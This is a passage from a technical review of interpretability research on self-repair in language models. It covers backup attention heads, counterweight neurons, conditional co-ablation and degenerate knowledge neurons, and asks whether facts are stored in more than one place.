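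Some evidence also counts against the hypothesis. Previous-token and induction heads don't appear to have backups. In the task about Mary and John, the heads that steer attention away from "John" belong to a circuit with several dependent steps, which later layers could not easily repeat. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, while others may take too many resources to duplicate. The hypothesis may therefore hold for only some of a model's tasks.

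McGrath and colleagues don't know what the compensating attention layers in their study responded to either. They leave open whether a later layer detects that the ablated layer's output is missing or that the model still lacks information it needs for the prediction.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent takeovers are a later component's ordinary response to a changed signal from an earlier one. In their account, the later component has a fixed sensitivity to that signal, which also operates in the intact model. Ablation changes the signal, so the later component's output changes, as it would if a different prompt had changed the signal.

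An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. A component that switches on when the signal falls below a threshold would look the same as one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the signal in steps, using the paired true and false statements described earlier.

For each pair, they recorded how active the main neuron was on each version of the statement. They then set its activation to

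*a*(λ) = *m* − (λ/2) × Δ

where *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the present one. The number λ is the *dose*. Suppose the neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. On the true statement, *m* is 4 and Δ is −4. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at 6, and a dose of −1 sets it to 2, so that it signals "false". At a dose of 0 it sits at 4 and no longer distinguishes the two statements.

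Every conventional ablation of this neuron also delivers a dose, equal to 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ, where *v* is the replacement value. Zeroing the neuron in the example gives a dose of −2, which makes it signal "false" twice as strongly as it does when the model reads the false statement.

Mean ablation gives an average dose of 0 if the reference prompts contain equal numbers of true and false statements. But the dose can be far from 0 for a single pair whose two activations differ only slightly, and it reached a magnitude of 5.1 in these experiments. The effect of resample ablation within the same task depends on which statement is randomly drawn, since another true statement changes little and a false one reverses the signal. Some of the variation that earlier studies treated as noise may come from differences in dose, but this would need testing on their tasks.

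#### The straight-line law

At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component contributed to the correct verdict. They gave the component the activation it would have on the partner statement at the same strength of signal, and recorded how much of the model's margin for the right verdict disappeared. A positive contribution, *E*, means that the component supports the verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They found that the contribution follows approximately a straight line:

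*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The intercept, "own", is the component's contribution at dose 0, when the main neurons carry no information about which statement is true. The slope, γ, measures how strongly the component responds to those neurons. If γ is positive, the component passes their signal on, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a *relay*. They call a component with negative γ a *counterweight*, because it contributes less when the signal is strong and more when it is weak or reversed.

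The paper's fitted values for four MLP neurons give the following contributions, in logits:

| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (λ = +1) | Neutral (λ = 0) | Reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.791 | −0.393 | +0.005 |
| Llama, layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
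| Qwen, layer 25, no. 11824 | +0.068 | +0.045 | +0.113 | +0.068 | +0.023 |

The Mistral neuron in layer 31 clearly shows anti-erasure. It opposes the verdict in the intact model, opposes it half as much at the neutral dose, and has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. The Qwen neuron is a relay, and its support for the verdict shrinks with the main signal.

The Llama neuron changes from opposing the correct verdict to supporting it only after the main neuron has begun to signal the wrong one. With only two verdicts, opposing the wrong one favours the right one, so the change need not be a takeover. In recall, by contrast, lowering the logit of "football" would not single out "baseball" among all the other sports.

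The Mistral neuron in layer 24 is harder to explain this way. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model, yet it supports the correct verdict at the neutral dose. The main neurons can't be supplying the relevant information at that dose, so the information must come by another route. The neuron therefore behaves like a backup component on a small scale, even though its negative slope makes it a counterweight. The law only describes how a component's contribution changes with the signal, so a counterweight may or may not have information of its own.

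#### How well the law fits

Across the four models, the main neurons could influence 81 components. The paper calls these "directions" because some are single neurons and others are individual channels or combinations of channels within a head or MLP layer. Sixty-eight had slopes reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold.

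This test showed that the 68 components respond to the main neurons, but not that each response is linear. To test for linearity, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at three doses and used them to predict the contributions at two doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model.

A slightly curved line predicted the new points considerably better, as did joining the measured points on either side. The response is therefore smooth and roughly linear, with some real curvature. For most components it levels off beyond a dose of −1, so the law holds only within the range of activations that the paired statements produce.

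Other results support the claim that the response is part of the intact network. The base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning, contain the same counterweights. The researchers also compared the direction each main neuron writes in with the directions that later components read. The closer the match, the steeper the slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But the match predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so it isn't specific to compensation.

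A single compensating neuron can have a substantial effect. When the signal was fully reversed in Gemma, one neuron restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones. The corresponding neuron in Llama made almost no difference.

#### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues also returned to the task about Mary and John. They varied the signal from two of the name-mover heads, 9.6 and 9.9, by swapping the names in the prompt. Ten heads in the circuit lie in later layers, where the change could reach them. Seven followed the law, all of them counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had the steepest slope, about seven times the next steepest.

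Two of the other three heads, 10.1 and 10.6, barely responded, although Wang and colleagues had classed both as backups. The third, 11.10, had a curved response that became nearly straight when the researchers also controlled head 10.7, so 11.10 had apparently been responding to the name movers through that head.

The result supports the idea that much of the backup behaviour in this circuit is a graded response. But the experiment didn't fully repeat the original ablation, because the third name mover, head 10.0, was still working. That head was one of the seven counterweights, so even a regular name mover contributes more when the others weaken. The count also depends on the reference values, and under another convention the researchers tried, all ten heads had reliable slopes.

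#### What the dose experiments leave open

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they audited. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 30%, because the audit covered one prominent neuron in each of three models and tested replacing a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream. Deleting a component usually does, and they say that the audit's result does not carry over to deletion.

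Judging whether a statement is true also differs from recalling a fact, and the researchers say that tasks where a model generates an answer remain an open question. If many answers were possible, a single ablation would no longer correspond to one dose, because each later component could respond to a different part of the signal.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues claim that it has one. They make a good case for a common pattern on two tasks, but their evidence doesn't remove the need for other mechanisms. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is unconnected to the signal in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation. Later searches for such components have found evidence that some heads are recruited.

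Ahmad and colleagues conjecture that if an edit suppresses one component that expresses some knowledge, the components coupled to it remain in place, which might help explain why models can quickly relearn what they were supposed to forget. They ran no unlearning experiment and leave partial recovery after unlearning to future work.

### Layers that correct their neighbours

Patrawala and colleagues found corrections between neighbouring layers, without any ablation, in five of the seven model families they studied. These corrections develop during training. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent after 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers after 21%, and kept strengthening until the end.

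The next layer reverses only some parts of a layer's output. To find which parts, the researchers calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. Among the directions that made up most of the earlier layer's output, the responses fell into two groups: the next layer removed nearly all of what the earlier layer had written in some directions, and added about half as much again in the others. Simply scaling down everything from earlier layers would not produce this pattern.

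Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones after gathering more context through attention. For example, when a model reads "202" at the end of "1,808,202", one layer might write features for several possible sizes of number and the next might keep only "million". Corrections are more frequent later in a text and on tokens such as digits and punctuation, whose meaning depends on context. This is consistent with the idea, but the researchers did not test it directly.

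In a separate test, researchers removed a layer's contribution before it reached the next layer, whose output then pointed partly in the same direction as the missing contribution. This looks like compensation, and it was strongest in early layers. However, the researchers caution that such a drastic change puts the model in a state it never normally reaches.

These corrections can't account for all of the counterweights. In the Mistral model, the main neurons are in layers 19 and 20, far from the strongest counterweight in layer 31.

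### Why would training produce this?

Self-repair protects a model from a kind of damage it never suffers in ordinary use, so it looks like a waste of parameters, as McGrath and colleagues point out. Wang and colleagues' guess that dropout was responsible was reasonable, because a network that loses random parts of its activity during training would benefit from backups.

The Chinchilla model compensated even though it was trained without dropout or related methods that skip whole layers at random. Dropout could still make backups more common in models that use it. Testing this would require training the same model with and without dropout, which none of these studies did.

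Dropout may even prevent the corrections between neighbouring layers. The two model families without these corrections, GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, both have dropout after their attention and MLP sublayers, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this may be why. The link is tentative because there are only two such families, and they differ from the others in many other ways.

McGrath and colleagues propose that training might cause a kind of "natural dropout". If an update to the weights occasionally broke a component, a network that could work without it would have an advantage during training, even though no component fails afterward. They stress that this is a conjecture. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap, but they don't explain how it would lead to self-repair.

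Training may never have favoured self-repair as such. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models had a dedicated repair mechanism, but grew more doubtful after discovering the role of normalisation, which compensates only because of how it divides the final vector. They suspect that more cases will turn out to be side effects of ablations that push a network into unfamiliar states.

The dose experiments also suggest that compensation is a side effect. But if it comes from components that oppose the answer in every run, we still need to know why a model would learn to oppose its own answers. It may do so to correct bad proposals. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the opposing components recalibrate the prediction, which might keep the model from becoming too confident.

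To help answer part of this question, Patrawala and colleagues suggest changing the architecture so that neighbouring layers correct each other less, and then checking whether the model predicts text better. If it did, the corrections would probably be a consequence of the architecture's limits rather than the most efficient way to process text.

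## How can backups that do nothing in the intact model be found?

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 small by removing the name movers and then searching the damaged model. The backups contribute little in the intact model, so an ordinary search for important components would miss most of them. An unlearning edit faces the same difficulty, because disabling every component that matters now could leave others that start to matter afterwards.

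### Why testing components one at a time fails

Researchers usually ablate each component alone and measure how much the output changes. Suppose two heads can copy "Mary", and the later one does so only if the earlier one hasn't. Ablating the later head changes nothing, because the earlier one still works. Ablating the earlier head changes little, because the later one replaces it. Both heads look unimportant, although the model needs at least one of them to produce the answer.

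Gong and colleagues, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this problem in GPT-2 small on 96 prompts like the one about Mary and John. In the intact model, the logit of the right name was 2.57 higher than the logit of the wrong one, a gap they call the margin. They then zeroed heads separately and in groups:

| Heads removed | Separate losses added up | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
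| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the three name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, and removing the eight backups lowered it by about the same amount. Removing all eleven lowered it 1.9 times as much as the separate removals combined, while random groups of the same size showed no such excess. About half of the margin still remained, so other parts of the model must also favour the right name.

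In the extreme case, a backup is completely dormant, which means that ablating it in the intact model has no effect at all. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single components can't always tell such a backup from an irrelevant component. Their proof uses a small example in which the answer receives a signal of strength

*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*

Here *q* is 1 while the primary components work and 0 after they are removed. The backup's activation, *a*, is 1 unless someone ablates the backup. When *q* is 1, the strength is 1 whatever *a* is, so the backup has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an active component with no connection to the answer. When *q* is 0, the strength equals *a*, so the backup supplies the whole signal.

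The proof shows only that such a network is possible. Real backups can be easier to detect, since the eight in GPT-2 small together add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model.

### Testing each candidate twice

Conditional co-ablation needs a *primary set*, the components already known to do the work, which the experimenter has to supply. The experimenter ablates a candidate while the primary set is working and records the change in the logits. The experimenter then removes the whole primary set, ablates the same candidate again and records the further change. The candidate's score is the growth in its effect:

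score(*u*) = *M*(effect of *u* with *S* removed) − *M*(effect of *u* with *S* present)

Here *u* is the candidate and *S* is the primary set. *M* is the variance of the logit changes across tokens, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model and averaged over the prompts. Shifting every logit equally therefore doesn't affect *M*, and changes to very unlikely tokens barely affect it.

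Suppose "Mary" and "John" are the only possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If ablating a head lowers the logit of "Mary" by *d* and doesn't change the logit of "John", *M* is 0.16*d*². A backup with a *d* of 0.1 before the removal and 0.5 after it scores 0.0400 − 0.0016 = 0.0384. A head with a *d* of 1.0 both before and after matters more, but it scores zero because its importance hasn't changed.

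*M* depends on the square of the changes, so the score doesn't show their direction. A head that begins to work against the answer after the removal can also score highly.

By a second theorem, this growth in a candidate's effect equals the sum of every interaction that includes the candidate and at least one member of the primary set. The interaction between two components is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of their separate effects, and the definition extends to larger groups. With three primary heads, there are seven interactions in the sum: three that include one primary head, three that include two, and one that includes all three.

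The larger groups matter if any one of the primary heads can do the job alone, because only removing those heads together would then expose the backup. The method measures only the total of the seven interactions, so it doesn't show which are large, and some may cancel each other out.

Scoring *N* candidates takes 2*N* + 2 forward passes over the prompts and requires no gradients. GPT-2 small has 141 heads besides the name movers, so the search takes 284 passes. Measuring only the interactions between pairs takes about twice as many passes, and trying every possible group of eight heads would take about three trillion. Searching the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with 48 prompts took six minutes on one GPU.

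The search could still miss a backup that has a backup of its own. If two heads can each replace the primary set, ablating just one of them after removing that set has little effect, because the other is still there. The experimenter can add the heads found so far to the primary set and search again, reusing the measurements from the intact model, but may not know when to stop.

### Recovering the known backups

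Gong and colleagues tested the method on the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They scored each ranking by its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.5.

| Heads ranked by | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Ablation effect in the intact model | 0.603 |
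| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in ablation effect | 0.941 |

These figures come from the seed-by-seed results in the latest version of the paper. That version's abstract gives 0.815 for the best gradient-based score, which would narrow the gap but not change which method did best.

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. A head can have a large effect after the removal only because it already had one, and subtracting the earlier effect excludes such heads.

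The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of the eight known backups were among the top eight candidates, and six were among the top 20. Disabling only the top eight would miss half of the known backups. Some of the other high-ranking heads may be real backups that Wang and colleagues didn't label.

To test whether the result depends on which heads are in the primary set, the researchers scored 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in the damage they caused, the size of the change in the output, and their depth in the network. Using these groups as the primary set gave an average AUC of only about 0.40, so removing equally important heads isn't enough to expose these backups.

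Omitting heads from the primary set harms the method less than including wrong ones. The AUC reached 0.94 with a single name mover in the set, but fell to 0.74 when four unrelated heads were added to the three name movers. The final and intermediate normalisation steps explain little of the result, since fixing their scaling factors at the intact model's values raised the AUC to 0.983 and preserved about 80% of the backups' growth.

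Some measurements of the intact model find backups nearly as well. Ranking heads by how strongly they attend to the right name from the end of the sentence gave an AUC of 0.96, and ranking them by how closely their activity varied with that of the name movers gave 0.93. Neither result contradicts the proof, which covers only measurements of one component's own activity and effect. But the attention ranking requires already knowing what a name mover looks like.

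The researchers also repeated Wang and colleagues' completeness test, to see whether the selected heads fill the gap in the known circuit. Incompleteness, the difference between the circuit's response to losing the name movers and the whole model's, was 0.47 for the circuit without its backups. Adding the top eight candidates reduced it to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented backups and 0.50 for random heads. (The abstract reports a fall from 0.75 to 0.21 instead.)

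Reducing incompleteness doesn't prove that the chosen heads are backups, however. Eight heads chosen only by their effect after the removal reduced it further, to 0.18, although just one of them was a documented backup.

Removing the selected heads along with the name movers also didn't have quite the same effect as removing the documented backups. The resulting margins differed by 0.99 on average, compared with 1.24 for random heads. Gong and colleagues call this a close match, but removing the documented backups lowers the margin by only 1.30 in total.

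### The freezing test

A high score shows that a head's effect grew, but not that the head's response helped preserve the answer. To test this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model. The frozen heads still made their normal contribution but could no longer respond to the removal.

Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and freezing the top eight candidates lowered it by 0.90. Freezing random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The selected heads' responses therefore help preserve the answer.

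The size of the loss from freezing heads is a poor guide to whether they are backups. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score produced a loss of 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. Freezing the heads whose activity varied most closely with that of the name movers produced a loss of 1.97. These losses can't be added together, because freezing a head also changes the input to later heads.

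### Recruited backups or standing counterweights?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that a reported backup is the release of a response already built into the intact model. The freezing result is compatible with this view. Suppose a head lowers the margin by 0.8 in the intact model and by 0.4 after an ablation. Freezing it at its intact output restores the full opposition, which lowers the margin by 0.4. Freezing a head that adds 0.1 in the intact model and 0.5 after the ablation also lowers the margin by 0.4. The test therefore doesn't show whether a head reduced its opposition or added support, or whether the response was gradual or sudden.

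Another experiment by Gong and colleagues supports the idea of a graded response. They reduced the name movers' output in steps of a quarter and measured the average size of the backups' output relative to the intact model. It rose from 1.000 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150. These increases are almost equal, with no threshold at which the backups switch on. However, the figures are averages over eight heads, so they could hide a sudden change in one of them.

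But fading opposition can't account for all of the recovery. The direct contributions to the margin changed as follows:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

As a group, the backups already raised the right name's logit, and this effect roughly tripled. The other heads' combined effect on that logit increased by about as much. These heads include the two that normally lower it, so part of the increase is probably from heads lowering it less. But their combined effect ended up positive, so at least some of them must also have raised the logit more than before.

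Much of the disagreement is about what "counterweight" means. By Ahmad and colleagues' definition, a component can be a counterweight even if it supports the answer throughout, and the backups as a group fit that definition. Both studies are therefore compatible with the claim that compensation comes from responses already present in the intact model. The narrower claim, that compensation happens only because components stop opposing the answer, conflicts with at least one of them.

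The two studies seem to disagree about head 10.6. It barely responded when Ahmad and colleagues varied two of the name movers, but its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed all three. The third name mover, 10.0, is in the same layer as head 10.6 and can't send it information, so removing 10.0 probably doesn't explain the difference.

A more likely reason is that the interventions removed different information. Swapping one name for another changes which name the name movers write but keeps what their outputs share for both names. Zeroing the heads removes the shared part too. If head 10.6 responds to a sign that some name has already been copied, it would react to zeroing but hardly at all to a swap. Neither team tested this explanation.

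Conditional co-ablation also tends to pick out counterweights whose effect grows after the removal. A neuron like the one in layer 31 of Mistral, whose opposition fades, would get a negative score because its effect shrinks. One like the neuron in layer 24, whose support grows from almost nothing, would get a positive score. This bias is useful for unlearning because it favours components that might supply the answer themselves.

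### Results on other models

No other model has a documented set of backups, so Gong and colleagues had to test the method indirectly. They used eight models from the Pythia, GPT-Neo, Gemma, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters. The models had to continue a random sequence of tokens that had already appeared once, a task they perform with induction heads.

In each model, the researchers removed the four strongest induction heads along with ten heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. They compared the damage with that from removing the same four heads and ten random ones. Removing the chosen heads caused more damage in all eight models, by factors ranging from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22 in Qwen2.5-7B.

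The method beat random heads but had no clear advantage over stronger baselines. In three of the eight models, ablating the next ten induction heads did more damage than ablating the chosen ones. The best gradient-based score, measured only in the intact model, did slightly better than the method on average across the model families. The test also measured total damage rather than growth, so the chosen heads may have been ordinary induction heads that were already active in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda's anecdotal finding that models don't seem to repair induction heads makes this more plausible.

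A separate test in GPT-2 small compared the scores with how much repair each head contributed, measured by freezing that head alone. The test covered 12 cases, made up of four kinds of primary head with three prompt templates each. The two rankings were positively correlated in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Evidence that the method can identify individual backups is still largely limited to one circuit in one small model.

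### A search that found no strong backup

Not every mechanism seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied how models predict whether a sentence should continue with a person or a thing. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should continue with a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" with one like "storm". The study tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B.

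They used a gradient-based method to rank the connections between components, which they call edges. They then looked for the smallest set that could restore 85% of the difference between the two kinds of sentence. This set contained 1.74% of the edges in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other models. Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked edges nearly eliminated the behaviour in all four models, while ablating other groups of 20 did much less damage.

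To look for a backup, Punzo and colleagues removed these core edges and searched the rest of the network again. They repeated the search after removing the full circuit. Neither search found a strong backup circuit in any of the four models.

The behaviour collapsed after the loss of only 20 edges, when most of the circuit was still available. Removing a full circuit might also remove its backups, because the circuits are large, but that can't explain this collapse. The result for GPT-2 small is especially informative because the same model has backups for copying names. Whether a model compensates evidently depends on the task as well as the model.

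Punzo and colleagues caution that their circuits are neither complete nor unique descriptions of what the models do. A different task setup, measure of success or method of replacing activations could reveal different structures. They also searched for circuits using only sentences that the model handled correctly and by a clear margin. Their result is therefore evidence against a strong backup under these tests, but it doesn't show that no backup exists.

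### What a test on factual recall would need

Neither conditional co-ablation nor the animacy study tested factual recall. Ahmad and colleagues came closest, with an experiment on true and false statements. Three of their four models had two main neurons for judging whether a statement was true, and they weakened each neuron separately and then both together. Later components responded more to the joint change than to either one alone. When the changes were small, the joint response also exceeded the sum of the separate responses. Each neuron thus masked part of the other's influence, as name movers and their backups do. But the models were judging statements, so the test didn't show whether a model could still produce a fact after losing several readers.

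On the Honus Wagner prompt, an experimenter could remove the heads that normally carry "baseball" to the last token, then look for heads whose effect grows. This could reveal other heads that read the fact, but they might all read it from the same store. Finding a second store would require removing the main MLP layers' output at "Wagner" and looking for other components there whose effect grows. Gong and colleagues have applied their score to slices of GPT-2 small's MLP layers, but only to check that the calculation works.

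## Is the same fact stored in more than one place?

To show that a model stores a fact twice, researchers would have to find two sets of weights that can each supply the fact without the other.

### Groups of neurons that can replace each other

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023) make the most direct claim that models store facts more than once, in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*. They built on the theory that particular MLP neurons, called *knowledge neurons*, store particular facts. For some facts, they found pairs of these neurons where the model still gave the right answer after losing either one, but not after losing both. They called these pairs *degenerate knowledge neurons*, after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job.

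To find knowledge neurons, they used a method called integrated gradients. It moves a neuron's activation from a baseline value *a*₀ to its normal value *a* and adds up the changes in the probability of the correct answer:

score = (*a* − *a*₀) × ∫₀¹ *F*′(*a*₀ + α(*a* − *a*₀)) dα

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability of the answer when the neuron's activation is *x*, and *F*′ is the slope of *F*. The baseline comes from the same prompt with a word replaced by an uninformative token. Neurons that score above a threshold count as knowledge neurons.

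If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals *F*(*a*) − *F*(*a*₀), which is how much the neuron's normal activation raises the probability of the answer. The score therefore measures how much the neuron matters to the answer, much as an ablation would. But a neuron can matter without storing the fact. For example, a neuron that promotes every sport could score well on the Honus Wagner prompt. A completely dormant backup would score zero, so the search would miss it.

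Chen and colleagues then suppressed each knowledge neuron alone and kept those whose suppression lowered the answer's probability by less than a set threshold. They suppressed these neurons in pairs and called a pair degenerate if suppressing both lowered the probability by more than a higher threshold. They tested only pairs because the number of possible groups doubles with every extra neuron.

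The first tests used multilingual versions of BERT and GPT, which might have stored each fact once per language. The researchers therefore repeated the search in the monolingual models BERT and GPT-2, and found degenerate pairs there too.

The team's own later work casts doubt on these pairs. *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, a preprint by Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), reapplied the original method to GPT-2, this time with a dataset of dated facts. Suppressing one neuron of a pair raised the answer's probability by 0.8% on average, and suppressing both lowered it by only 0.9%, so the model hardly depended on those pairs.

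#### Larger groups

The preprint introduced a method that allows groups of any size. It treats two neurons in adjacent layers as close if the weight between them is large, and measures longer distances along the shortest chain of knowledge neurons. Neurons join a group as the permitted distance grows, and a group counts as stable if it stays the same over a wide range of distances. The researchers kept a stable group only if the model still gave the answer a probability of at least 0.3 when that group was active.

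A fact's degenerate groups, *B*₁ to *B*ₙ, should then satisfy two conditions for every group *B*ᵢ:

*P*(all groups active) ≈ *P*(only *B*ᵢ active)

*P*(no group active) ≪ *P*(only *B*ᵢ active)

So any one group should be enough to keep the answer, and losing all of them should destroy it. The preprint gives these results for GPT-2, as percentage falls in the answer's original probability:

| Number of groups | Average fall with some suppressed | Fall with all suppressed |
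|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.9% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 44% |
| 4 | 12% | 92% |
| 5 | 11% | 53% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 32% |
| 7 | 7.8% | 61% |

The published version, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), describes the same pattern in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B. The probability fell by less than 20% when at least one group was left intact, and by about 40% to 60% when all were suppressed.

The results depend on how the neurons are grouped. With K-means, a standard clustering method, suppressing some of the groups in GPT-2 lowered the probability by 34% on average, and suppressing all of them lowered it by 39%. With the new method, the average drops were 9% and 56%.

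The results for LLaMA2-7B are weaker. For facts with two groups, losing both caused a fall only 12.8 percentage points larger than losing one did, compared with 45.1 points in GPT-2. K-means and another standard clustering method both produced slightly larger gaps than the new method in this case.

#### Are these groups copies?

Part of the pattern follows from how the researchers chose the groups. They kept only groups that could sustain the answer at a probability of 0.3 or more, so we should expect the answer to survive as long as one of them is active. They didn't select for the large fall that occurs when all the groups are inactive, so that fall is more informative.

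The researchers also excluded facts for which the answer's probability changed by more than 900%, reasoning that the model had not really learned them. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so this rule presumably removed cases in which suppressing neurons made the answer more than ten times as likely.

Even without any of the groups, the models typically gave the answer about half its original probability. The rest of the network must therefore contribute a lot, and each group is "sufficient" only in combination with it.

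Measuring probabilities can also make it look as if one group of neurons replaces another when their effects simply add. Suppose "baseball" and "football" are the only possible answers, and "baseball" leads by 3 logits, with two groups of neurons each contributing 1.5. The probability of "baseball" is 95% with both groups, 82% with one and 50% with neither. Losing one group lowers the probability by 14% of its original value, and losing both lowers it by 48%. These figures match the reported pattern, although neither group responds to the loss of the other and each supplies only half of the lead.

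This explanation works less well for facts with many groups. If five groups each added 0.6 to the lead, losing four of them would lower the probability by about 32%, well above the 20% limit that Chen and colleagues report. In some of the larger sets, the remaining groups may therefore really be replacing the lost ones.

A fact may be stored only once even if some neurons really can replace others. The degenerate neurons are concentrated in the middle and final layers, whereas the MLPs that enrich the vector at "Wagner" are mostly earlier. Two groups of late neurons might both respond to "baseball" after an attention head has carried it to the end of the prompt. Suppressing either group would then do little harm, even though both depend on the same earlier store.

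Researchers also disagree about whether integrated gradients can locate where a fact is stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues compared the method with their own, which restores parts of a damaged run, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). Integrated gradients gave scattered results that highlighted neither the subject's last token nor the middle MLP layers, although both stood out in the restoration experiments. The comparison used whole vectors instead of single neurons, so it doesn't directly test the search for knowledge neurons. Chen and colleagues themselves acknowledge that recent work increasingly challenges the theory behind that search.

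#### Neurons that serve several facts

Chen and colleagues distinguish degeneracy from simple redundancy because each group may also help with other facts. In their illustration, two groups store the dominant variant of COVID-19, but one also stores the capital of China and the other the capital of the United States. Deleting either group might leave the shared fact intact while damaging the other fact that group stores. The formal definition, however, doesn't require a group to help with any other fact.

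A fact-checking experiment in the 2023 paper suggests that the neurons respond to more than one fact. The researchers found degenerate neurons using some facts of a given type, then measured their activation on other facts of that type. They classified a statement as true if the average activation was high enough. On English facts in GPT-2, this gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.415. Asking the model directly gave 0.021, but that was a very weak baseline because the model accepted nearly every statement as true.

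Neurons that the researchers found using one country's capital helped them judge statements about another country's capital. This makes sense if many of the neurons respond to a type of answer, as Chughtai and colleagues' relation heads do, but would be surprising if each neuron stored only its own fact.

The neurons may also contain information specific to each fact. In the 2024 preprint, GPT-2's F1 score rose from 0.508 to 0.667 when the researchers used neurons found with the tested fact itself. However, finding those neurons required knowing the right answer, which gave this version of the test an advantage.

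Another experiment asked whether models use these neurons to learn. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B on facts dated 2019, with the correct answers replaced by wrong ones so that the models couldn't already know them. They then compared the neurons that changed most with the degenerate neurons for the corresponding facts from 2018:

| Share of neurons that changed substantially | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B |
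|---|---|---|
| Degenerate knowledge neurons | 80% | 82% |
| Ordinary knowledge neurons | 61% | 52% |
| Random neurons | 3% | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues argue that this overlap isn't an artefact, because they grouped the neurons by their weights before fine-tuning and the changes came afterwards. That answers a concern about the grouping but not about the attribution scores. Training tends to change weights that strongly affect the answer, and integrated gradients selects neurons that strongly affect it too. Ordinary knowledge neurons, which the researchers selected by attribution alone, also changed far more often than random ones.

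These studies provide some evidence of replacement within MLP layers, but they don't show that a fact is stored in more than one place. To show that, researchers would have to find that each group can put "baseball" into the vector at "Wagner" when the others are disabled. So far they have measured only the final answer, which several groups could support while relying on a single stored copy of the fact.

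### One store spread over many layers

Researchers who trace facts through a model often have to restore or block several layers at once to see a large effect. This could mean that different layers repeat the same information, or that each layer supplies only part of it.

#### Restoring parts of a damaged run

Meng and colleagues applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly. They first ran each prompt normally. They then added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Finally, they ran the noisy prompt again but restored part of the computation to its value from the normal run. If the probability recovered, the restored part carried information that the noise had destroyed.

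Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, even at a single layer, raised the probability of the correct answer, by 8.7 percentage points on average at layer 15. But restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer generally had almost no effect, and the researchers had to restore ten consecutive layers to see one. Restoring ten MLP outputs at that token raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, and ten attention outputs by 1.6.

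Restoring the residual stream vector at layer 15 had a much larger effect than restoring a single MLP output because the residual stream includes everything that earlier layers have written, while an MLP output includes only what its own layer adds.

For individual prompts, the best run of ten consecutive MLP outputs brought the probability back to 23.6% on average, not far below the original 27.0%. This slightly overstates the method's success, since the researchers picked the best run for each prompt after seeing the results, but it suggests that a limited stretch of layers often supplies most of what the model needs.

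#### Repetition or a sum?

Suppose ten layers each write one unit of a baseball signal to the vector at "Wagner", and the model answers "baseball" only if that vector contains at least six units. If we remove any one layer, nine units remain and the model still answers "baseball". If we start with a run in which all ten are damaged and restore any one, the vector contains only one unit and the model still doesn't answer "baseball".

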